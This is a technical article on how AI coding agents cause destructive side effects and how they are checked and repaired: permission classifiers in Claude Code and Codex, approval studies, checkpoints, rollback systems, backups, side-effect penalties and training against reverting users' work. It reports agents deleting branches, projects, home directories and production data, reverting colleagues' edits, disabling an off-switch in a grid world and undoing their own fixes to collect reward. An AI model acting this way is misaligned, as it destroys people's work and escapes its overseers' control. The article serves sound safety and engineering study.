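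### Judging what the user agreed to

Recognising that a command is destructive is often the easy part. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised it.

Suppose a user writes "clean up old branches", as in the case from Anthropic's incident log, and the agent tries to delete remote branches. The classifier receives the request and the delete command but not the list of branches, so it can't check how old they are. It can detect that the user named no branch and didn't mention the remote repository. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion because the request is vague and the action is irreversible.

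The user can then authorise the deletion, but has to be specific. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a forced push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. "You can force-push" isn't enough either, because it doesn't say which branch. By the same reasoning, "you can delete branches" shouldn't lift the block, but "delete the remote branches demo and login-test" should lift it for those two. The approval normally covers only that action, so the agent can't use it to delete a third branch an hour later.

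The classifier also enforces prohibitions the user states in conversation. If the user says "don't push", it blocks pushes it would normally allow until the user lifts the restriction. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit had no such check. But the classifier reads these restrictions from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that one can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long history. A written deny rule isn't lost this way.

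### What happens after repeated blocks

After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the next action.

During an unattended run, nobody is there to approve a command. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing hours of work because of one blocked command, but the agent may finish with part of the job undone, so it needs to list what it couldn't do in its final report.

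### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

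The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to an automatic check helps little if the person has stopped reading the prompts. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers caught only six. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would still have had to answer every prompt.

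About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people tire of prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have approved commands quickly from the start.

The testers also risked less than developers working on their own databases, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it chose clearly dangerous commands. But even if real users were several times as attentive as the testers, they could still catch fewer of these commands than auto mode.

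Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

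### How often the classifier is wrong

An earlier test used 52 overeager actions that agents had actually attempted, which Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. In each case, either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate on actions like these could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

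In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a forced push. This may explain why it did worse here than in the August study, where the commands were clearly dangerous, although Anthropic had also changed auto mode in the meantime. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test, AmPermBench, in which automatic permission systems also missed some overreaching actions when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

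Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would then block more harmless work. In the March version, a fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer, erring on the side of blocking, and a slower review then rechecked whatever the filter had flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

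At these rates, the filter alone would wrongly block about 42 of 500 harmless tool calls, and both stages together would block about two. At the higher rate, auto mode would probably stop to ask users so often that they would go back to switching it off. Anthropic accepts the extra misses but says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Automatic review in Codex

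OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. It covers less than auto mode because Codex already runs commands in a sandbox. A separate reviewer agent checks an action only when the main agent asks to go outside the sandbox or to use a tool that needs approval.

Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts.

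| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | most shell commands, including those in the project folder | requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Output of earlier commands | mostly withheld | relevant output included |
| Agent's messages to the user | withheld | included |
| Stops after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
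| On by default | yes, in interactive sessions | no |

In the branch example, Codex's reviewer could see the list of branches and perhaps their dates. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI's *Auto-review* says it rarely does. But it never reviews a deletion that the sandbox permits. In April, a Codex agent deleted a whole project during a rewrite. If the agent was working inside its permitted folder, a reviewer of this kind would not have reviewed the deletion.

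Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. If the employees were always right, it wrongly blocked the other 0.9%, but some employees may have approved requests without checking them, in which case a few of those denials were justified. Auto-review also denied 90.3% of a set of artificial overeager actions. This result can't be used to rank it against Anthropic's product, which had a lower rate on the 52 real overeager actions, because OpenAI built its own test cases.

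OpenAI's confirmation policy, which reduced harmful outcomes in OpenAI's workplace tests, relies on the agent to apply it to its own actions, for example by pausing before it makes a purchase or sends certain messages. If the agent wrongly believes that a folder is its own scratch space, it may delete the folder without asking. A separate reviewer might question that belief.

### When a dangerous command looks harmless

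Every one of these checks depends on knowing what a command will affect, and the text of the command often doesn't reveal it.

| Command | What decides whether it does harm | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | whether there are uncommitted edits | `git status` |
| `rm -rf test-env` | whether the folder contains links to live files | a listing that shows links |
| `npm run db:push` | what the stored script does, and to which database | the script and the database settings |
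| `volumeDelete` with an identifier | whether the volume belongs to production | the provider's records |
| `git push origin --delete demo` | whether a colleague still needs the branch | the colleague |

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if it lacked context about the user's environment. By default, the classifier treats a machine as sensitive if its name contains "prod" or "production". It would not treat a live database called "customers-2" as sensitive unless the user had listed it. Companies can describe their important systems in the settings, but they must keep the description up to date.

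A user's own rules can also let a risky command skip review. If a developer has allowed `npm run db:push` because it was safe on a test database, Claude Code won't send it to the classifier, even if the project's settings now point to the live database. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends such rules, so that the classifier reviews nearly every shell command.

A check can block a command whose target is unclear. Auto mode blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if it can't find where the conversation gave the variable a value, and the agent then has to write out the full path. This would catch many deletions with a lost or empty variable. It might not catch one like the HOME mistake, where the agent had set a temporary value earlier, because a classifier that read the earlier command could make the same mistake as the agent and treat the temporary value as still in effect. As a separate safeguard, no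 allow rule in Claude Code can approve `rm -rf ~`.

For *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Vorwerck interviewed customers whom Anthropic chose to feature. Some of them don't leave these cases to the classifier. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block recursive deletes outright in their settings. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. A person can do that for a twenty-minute session, especially if they know which database is live.

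## Undoing an agent's actions

In Anthropic's comparison of 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode let about one in nine through, so a team also needs a way to repair damage. Restoring local files is simplest, and reversing changes to outside services is much harder.

### File checkpoints in coding tools

Many coding agents save checkpoints, which are copies of files that the user can restore. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt and backs up a file before changing it with an editing tool. The user can pick an earlier prompt from a menu and restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps the copies for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

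Anthropic warns that rewinding to these checkpoints does not undo changes made by shell commands or by most subagents, and that it skips files that are links. For example, it says rewinding doesn't reverse a file edit made with the common shell command `sed -i` unless an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation. Most of the deletions in the incidents above came from shell commands, some of them run by subagents, so checkpoints of this kind would have saved few of the files. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that checkpoints in the programming environment VS Code don't reverse terminal commands, network requests or deployments either.

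The harness can identify which file its own editing tool is about to change, but it can't easily predict what a shell command will touch. One solution is to copy the whole project. The coding agent Cline does this every time it changes a file or runs a command, using a hidden Git repository separate from the project's own (Cline's *Checkpoints* calls it a "shadow" repository). Google's *Checkpointing* describes a similar repository for Gemini CLI, stored in the user's home directory. If an agent deleted the home directory, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, it would delete those checkpoints too. Copying the project also doesn't protect anything outside it, and Kiro tracks no files outside the working folder either.

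Restoring a whole project can destroy other people's work. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, used to undo changes by returning the entire workspace to an earlier state. This reversed the effects of shell commands, but GitHub warned that it also reversed the user's own edits, deleted every file created since, and could not be undone. In August, GitHub (2026) announced a version that preserves later edits by restoring only files that Copilot changed and skipping any whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote.

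The new version is safer for shared work, but it has size limits. It skips files over 10 megabytes, and if more than 500 files change in one turn, it saves none of that turn's changes. An agent that deleted thousands of files in one turn would exceed that limit, and the user would have no copy from that turn when they most needed one. GitHub's page describing the new behaviour still shows the old warning, so users may not know which to expect.

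Codex had no built-in undo in April 2026, according to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). An experimental undo command had caused more problems than it solved and had been removed by then, so users had to rely on Git.

Replit's checkpoints cover more, including the contents of the development database, but *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that the production database needs a separate restore. A user who overlooks the option could end up running last week's program on this week's database structure.

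### Snapshot, run, check

Databases have long used transactions to avoid half-finished work. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or leave nothing behind. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, from December 2025, applies this idea to an agent's commands. Its prototype runs harmless commands such as `git status` directly and blocks those on a list of destructive commands. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder, then restores the copy if the command reports an error or discards the copy if the command reports success.

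The test used a Python project of about 250 megabytes and ten scenarios, half of them ordinary and half containing errors or destructive commands. Each of four categories had 20 attempts, and all 80 went as intended. The prototype let harmless commands run, blocked those on a prepared list, reversed the failures and kept the valid changes. But 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The test also provides little evidence of how the prototype would handle destructive commands that aren't on the list.

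The reported overhead of 14.5% doesn't match the timings given with it. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 1.82 seconds or 39%. Most of the delay comes from copying the folder, so it grows with the project's size. At the same speed, copying 25 gigabytes would delay every such command by about three minutes.

A bigger weakness is how the prototype detects errors. Programs finish with an exit code, a number that is zero for success, and the prototype restores the folder only if the code isn't zero. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, `rm` returns zero because the deletion succeeded, and the prototype would then discard the only copy. It can also undo useful work, because a test program normally returns an error code when a test fails, and the prototype would then erase the report that explains the failure.

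Keeping the copy until the tests pass or the user has looked at the result would fix much of this. It would use more disk space, though file systems that store only the changed parts keep the increase fairly small.

### Restoring files, programs and a database together

Restoring a folder doesn't restart a program that the agent stopped or reverse a change to a remote database. Planarian, a system that Guo and colleagues presented in September 2026, tries to return the folder, the program and the database to the same earlier moment.

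To save a state, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish and freezes the agent's sandbox. It saves the files and the memory of running programs, where possible storing only what has changed since the previous save. It also records the current position in a log of the agent's calls to remote services, then resumes the sandbox. Much of this can happen while the agent is waiting for the model's next response.

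Planarian prepares to reverse each change to a remote database because it can't freeze the database. The agent's requests pass through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the database. If the agent sends a request to change the price in 200 rows, the proxy first saves the old rows, then makes the change, then records which rows changed. All three steps run as one database transaction. To roll back, Planarian works through its log from the newest change to the oldest, puts the old values back, and then restores the files and programs.

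The agent also needs to know that its actions have been undone. If Planarian also rewound the conversation, the agent might repeat the failed approach, but if it left the conversation unchanged, the agent might look for files that no longer exist. Guo and colleagues therefore keep the conversation and add a description of the restored state and of what went wrong the last time the agent continued from it.

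| Test | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% | not reported |

For these timings, Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's commands once and replayed them, rolling back at set points. The results show that saving and restoring are fast, but the replays did not test whether an agent or user would notice a mistake and choose the right point to return to. The largest gain in quality came from letting an agent retry in a Mario game, where its score was 15 times as high. In two other games, scores were 1.4 times as high.

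Planarian assumes that nobody else is changing the part of the remote service that the agent uses, so a rollback would presumably erase a colleague's later correction to one of those 200 prices. The prototype's proxy can reverse only database changes, and Planarian rejects remote requests that it can't reverse, so an agent couldn't send email through the proxy.

Few research systems offer any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that carry information from one task to the next. It found a rollback mechanism in 27, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Even the 27 is a generous count, because it combines correcting an agent's own memory, cancelling a half-finished job and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer still. The survey dates from June,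 before Planarian, and it covers research works, so it doesn't show what share of products offer undo.

### When the last of four steps fails

When a service can't restore an earlier state, an agent needs compensating actions. Suppose an agent has to set up a sign-up page for a workshop and invite 40 customers. It creates a server, adds an address record (which connects a web name to the server), writes 40 rows to a customer database, and submits the invitations to an email service. The email service rejects the whole batch, and the user decides to cancel the workshop.

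| Step | Cancelling action | Order | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the server | terminate it | third | the charge for the time it ran |
| Add the address record | delete it, or restore the previous one | second | copies held by other computers, for a while |
| Write 40 rows | delete them by their recorded identifiers | first | copies in any report or backup made meanwhile |
| Send the emails | none needed, because none went out | – | nothing |

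The agent should undo its steps in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it terminated the server first, the domain name would still point to the server's old address. The provider might give that address to another customer, and visitors to the workshop page could then arrive at that customer's site. Other computers may also keep a copy of the address record for some time, often an hour, so it is safest to delete the record, wait for the copies to expire, and then terminate the server.

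An action that undoes an earlier one can also fail, so it should be safe to repeat. Running "terminate server srv-81" twice does no further harm, but running "reduce the invitation count by 40" twice subtracts 80. If a colleague has since changed a row, the agent should leave that row as it is and report it.

Suppose the email service sends 25 invitations before it fails. The agent can't recall them, and cancelling everything else would make things worse, because 25 customers would have a broken link and the database would lose the record of their invitations. If the workshop can still go ahead, sending the remaining 15 invitations is probably better than undoing anything. If it can't, the agent can send the 25 customers a correction and leave a notice on the page for a few days.

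The agent was right to leave the emails until last. If it had sent them first and then failed to create the server, all 40 customers would have received a dead link. An agent should normally finish and test every reversible step before it starts one it can't undo.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses reversibility to decide when an agent needs approval. The agent can edit files without asking because the harness records the old contents in an undo journal. If an action can't be undone and no permission limits its reach in advance, a second model reviews it and looks for a safer way to do the same work. A person decides only if that fails. Some irreversible actions still go ahead without review. For example, an agent may push to a permitted branch, but rewinding the agent won't take back the push.

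### Retrying half-finished work

When a step fails, agents often run the whole script again. In the workshop example, that would create a second server and another 40 rows. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often this kind of recovery does harm. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, which simulates applications for tasks such as shopping, email and payments. Agents in AppWorld write short blocks of Python, each of which may make several changes. If the third change in a block fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent sees only an error.

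In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failed code blocks with at least one write (a request to change something) before the line that failed. In 70.6% of these, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again. This count comes from analysing the code, so some of the earlier writes may not have succeeded. Repeating a write can also be harmless, as when an agent sets a delivery address to the same value twice, but placing the same order twice buys two products.

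To find out how often harm followed, the researchers reran the recorded code from a random sample of 200 cases. They saved the applications' databases before the failed block, just after it and at the end of the run. By comparing the first two copies, they confirmed that in 145 cases the block had changed something before it failed. They then compared the last two copies with the task to check whether the agent had gone on to make a change that the task didn't allow.

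Trofimov and Novikov could judge the outcome in 143 of the confirmed cases, and 30 of those recoveries were harmful. After adjusting for the sample's higher proportion of recent models compared with the full set of runs, they estimate that 24.6% of recoveries were harmful, with a range of about 16% to 34%. Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something, four destroyed existing data, and six made a new but wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. In three cases an agent emptied a shopping cart that existed before it started. The damage remained at the end of all 30 runs.

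These rates may not apply to current agents. Only nine of the 200 cases involve models from 2026, a single set-up of one small model accounts for more than half of the 143, and nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping application. The failed block also may not have caused the harm, because an agent can order the wrong product without any earlier error.

Programmers usually prevent duplicate operations with an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the service acts only once even if it receives the request twice. In a small trial of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had a model supply these keys. Harm didn't measurably fall, because the model tended to give a repeated operation a new key.

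The harness could instead derive the key from the contents of the request. That would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared requests. But in 30 cases it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, after a shop rejects an order, the agent may need to add the same product to the cart again.

An agent would avoid many duplicates if it checked the current state before trying again. If the agent in the workshop example lists its servers after the failure, it will find the one it already made. The harness can help by returning a list of the calls that succeeded along with the error. A monitor that checks only for repeated calls isn't enough. The one Trofimov and Novikov tried found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm.

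### Backups an agent can't delete

When no undo works, the team has to restore a backup. The PocketOS deletion showed that backups must be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access. The simplest arrangement is to run the backup program in a separate cloud account, with its own password, and have it fetch data from production. Production then holds no credential for the backups, so an agent that finds every token on the production server still can't delete the backups. If production has to send the data, its token should let it add new copies but not change or remove old ones.

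A replica is a second database that continuously copies the first. It keeps a service running when a machine fails, but it can't be used to undo a mistaken deletion because it copies the deletion too, usually within seconds.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). The company had been warned on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when another customer lost a database volume. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent.

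During the new window the volume is frozen, and nobody can browse or attach it. The support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains that Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link that cancels the deletion. The email also alerts them to a deletion that an agent may not have reported. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told a customer in August who wanted a volume gone sooner that the window can't be shortened. This is inconvenient for the customer, but it should also stop an agent from skipping the delay.

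Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change under which deleting a storage volume first creates a snapshot, which Snowflake later removes.

Delayed deletion protects only against deleting the volume. If an agent empties a table in the database, the volume stays in place and the team has to rely on its backups.

### How much data a restore loses

The loss depends on two periods. Let *a* be the time between the last good backup and the mistake, and *d* the time between the mistake and its discovery. If the team simply restores the last good backup,

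*data lost* = (*a* + *d*) × *rate of new data*.

*a* can be anything up to the interval between backups, and averages half that interval. Suppose a shop takes 40 orders an hour and an agent corrupts its price table at 17:30 on Monday. The shop backs up either nightly at 02:00 or every hour on the hour.

| Backups | Noticed at 18:30 on Monday | Noticed at 11:00 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 16.5 hours, 660 orders | 57 hours, 2,280 orders |
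| Hourly | 1.5 hours, 60 orders | 42 hours, 1,680 orders |

If nobody notices the damage until Wednesday, backing up hourly instead of nightly reduces the loss by only about a quarter. Noticing within an hour reduces it by 71%, even with nightly backups. More frequent backups help most when the damage is obvious, such as when a whole database disappears and the service stops.

The shop can save at least some of these orders by copying the damaged database before restoring the backup, then adding the later orders by hand or with a script. Some databases also keep a log of every change and can return to a chosen minute, which reduces *a* to almost zero. The shop would still have to recover separately the orders taken after the mistake but before anyone noticed it.

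The time to discovery also determines how long to keep backups. If the shop keeps seven days of copies and discovers the mistake after ten days, every copy contains it. A 48-hour deletion window can also be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads the email until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the window has closed.

A team can't rely on any of these figures until it has restored a backup successfully. To test this, the team can assume that the production account and everything in it are gone, load the newest remaining copy into an empty database, and compare the number of records and the date of the latest one with what it expects. At PocketOS, such a test would have shown in advance that the newest usable copy was months old. The team should also time the restore, because customers are without the service until it finishes.

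## Training agents to preserve and clean up

Sandboxes, approval checks and backups limit the damage a careless model can do, and developers can also train the model to be more careful. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns only from what the score measures, so if the score depends only on whether the tests pass, an agent that deletes a colleague's branch along the way gets the same score as one that leaves it alone.

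### A vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize that, but the room also has electrical sockets, walls and much else, and nobody can list every possible disruption. A programmer would have the same trouble listing everything in a cloud account that an agent should leave alone.

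"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. It argued that side effects tend to be harmful because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they want them. The same penalty might also work for many tasks, since neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over furniture.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the idea as a formula. At each step the agent receives

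*r* − *β* × *d*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the current state deviates from some baseline state, and *β* sets how much the deviation matters. The agent can still make changes that the task needs. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. The few seconds it saves by walking through a vase should not.

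### Measuring the disturbance

One simple choice of *d* is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But every irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a finer measure, relative reachability:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline state, *N* is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. *R*(*b*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *b* to *x*. In an environment without randomness, it equals *γ*ⁿ if the fastest route takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no route. The discount *γ* is above 0 and at most 1. When it is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

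Suppose a folder contains a colleague's note, and an agent has added a scratch file. The agent can create or delete the scratch file in one step. It can also delete the note in one step, but can't recreate it. Each file is either present or absent, so the folder has four possible states. The baseline is the folder as it would be if the agent had done nothing, with the note and no scratch file.

| What the agent leaves behind | *d* with *γ* = 1 | *d* with *γ* = 0.9 |
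|---|---|---|
| the note only | 0 | 0 |
| the note and the scratch file | 0 | 0.0475 |
| neither file | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Deleting the note makes two of the four states permanently unreachable, so its penalty in the middle column is 2/4, or 0.5. Leaving the scratch file has no penalty there because the agent could still remove it. With a discount of 0.9, the penalty for leaving the scratch file is a tenth of the penalty for deleting the note. That ordering is sensible for an agent on shared work, which should tidy up but care far more about other people's files.

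The weight *β* still has to be large enough. For example, emptying the whole folder might earn a task reward of 10, while deleting only the scratch file takes longer and earns 9. If the penalty is counted once and *γ* = 1, the agent keeps the note only if 0.5*β* is more than 1, so it deletes the note when *β* is below 2.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach other states. They call the method attainable utility preservation:

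*penalty* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*adjusted reward* = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × *penalty* / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

The agent is in state *s* and considers action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward and *λ* is the weight. The designer also supplies side goals, numbered by *i*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the discounted future reward the agent could earn on side goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the second sum stops the penalty from depending on the units of the side goals.

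Three side goals for the same folder might be compiling the project, using the figures in the note, and storing a large file. If the agent does nothing, it could earn 10, 6 and 4 on them, 20 in all. If it deletes the note, it could earn 10, 0 and 5, with the last rising because there is slightly more space. The changes add up to a penalty of 0 + 6 + 1 = 7. With Turner and colleagues' usual *λ* of 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23. If it deletes only the scratch file, it might earn 10, 6 and 5, and lose about 0.03.

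The extra space counts against the agent even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues deliberately penalize gains as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent about to be shut down could hide or disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve. Similarly, an agent that copies a broad cloud token into its workspace has damaged nothing yet, but it can now do much more, and only a penalty on gains would discourage that. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty can also discourage useful changes.

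The side goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent might push a crate into a corner or bump into a person. Five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. The researchers take this as evidence that an agent's ability to pursue one goal is usually correlated with its ability to pursue many others.

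### Compared with what?

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Suppose Ana asks an agent to change one file, and Ben edits two others while the agent works. Let *d* be the number of files that differ from the baseline.

| Baseline | Agent leaves Ben's edits | Agent reverts Ben's edits |
|---|---|---|
| The project as it was at the start | 3 | 1 |
| The project as it would be if the agent had never acted | 1 | 3 |
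| The project as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest step | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the agent has changed Ana's file before the latest step. When the baseline is the starting state, the agent lowers its penalty by undoing Ben's work. Amodei and colleagues had warned that such an agent would resist all change, including changes made by other agents.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square. Without any penalty, it mostly ignored the sushi and scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is ideal. With a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as its baseline, it took the sushi off the belt, so nobody could eat it, and scored 0.

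A baseline in which the agent never acted solves this problem but creates another, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A coding agent with the same incentive might fix a bug, collect the reward for passing the tests, and then restore the bug.

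Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removes the reason to offset, because the agent is penalized once for each change. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this baseline worked well with both relative reachability and attainable utility. But cleaning up is also a kind of offsetting. In the scratch-file example with a discount of 0.9, the agent receives a penalty of 0.0475 for creating the file and another 0.0475 for deleting it, so it does better to leave the file. The baseline in which the agent never acted encourages deletion, because the penalty continues until the file is gone. An agent that should preserve its result and remove its scratch work needs a baseline that treats the two differently, and neither formula provides one.

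### Why the formulas haven't moved into coding agents directly

Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure compares every possible state with every other. A project with 40 files that can each be present or absent has about 1.1 trillion states, even ignoring the files' contents. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a sample of representative states instead. Their agent also needed a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if it had done nothing.

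Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the tables unusable.

Delayed effects are a further difficulty. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the run two steps later. The version that compared only single steps disabled it, because most of the effect came later. Such a comparison could also miss a rented server that an agent leaves running, since it does very little harm in the first minute.

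*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on these penalties by replacing the *Q* values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting *λ* while the system runs. It gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Such a guarantee is more useful for small, frequent errors than for wiping a production database, which must not happen even once.

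### A simulated user who keeps editing

Amodei and colleagues also suggested that an agent could learn what to leave alone by practising on many tasks. OpenAI's training for its coding models is closer to that idea. It targets the tendency of Codex models to react destructively to a user's edits. OpenAI describes the same method for GPT-5.3-Codex and two earlier models, starting with OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025):

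1. The model works on a coding task during reinforcement learning.
2. A simulated user makes edits that conflict with the model's own.
3. The model can work around these edits or revert them.
4. If it has not reverted them during the run, it receives positive reinforcement.

An agent that reverts Ben's edits because they don't match what it remembers acts as if its baseline were the starting state. OpenAI's method corrects this one error without a general formula for side effects. OpenAI presumably also rewarded the model for finishing the task, because otherwise a model that did nothing would earn the full reward, but it doesn't report how it balanced the two rewards.

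To check the results of training, OpenAI built a test that measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores come from three system cards, including OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
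| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 |

If the score is the share of trials a model passed, failures fell from about one in three to one in ten. The test contains deliberately planted conflicts, so agents should fail much less often in ordinary work.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the simulated user, because these models differ in many other ways and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of one model trained with and without the conflicting edits. The largest improvement came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also instructed the command-line version of Codex to clarify conflicts with the user. OpenAI later explained that it had evaluated earlier models with extra prompts of this kind, so some of the improvement may be due to the prompts.

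### Learning to undo its own work

The GPT-5.5 card also reports training that targets cleanup much more directly. OpenAI observed that destructive actions can be especially common when an agent reverts files or cleans up in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing. It therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes at the end of a long run while protecting a simulated user's work, then tested four models on difficult cases.

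| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

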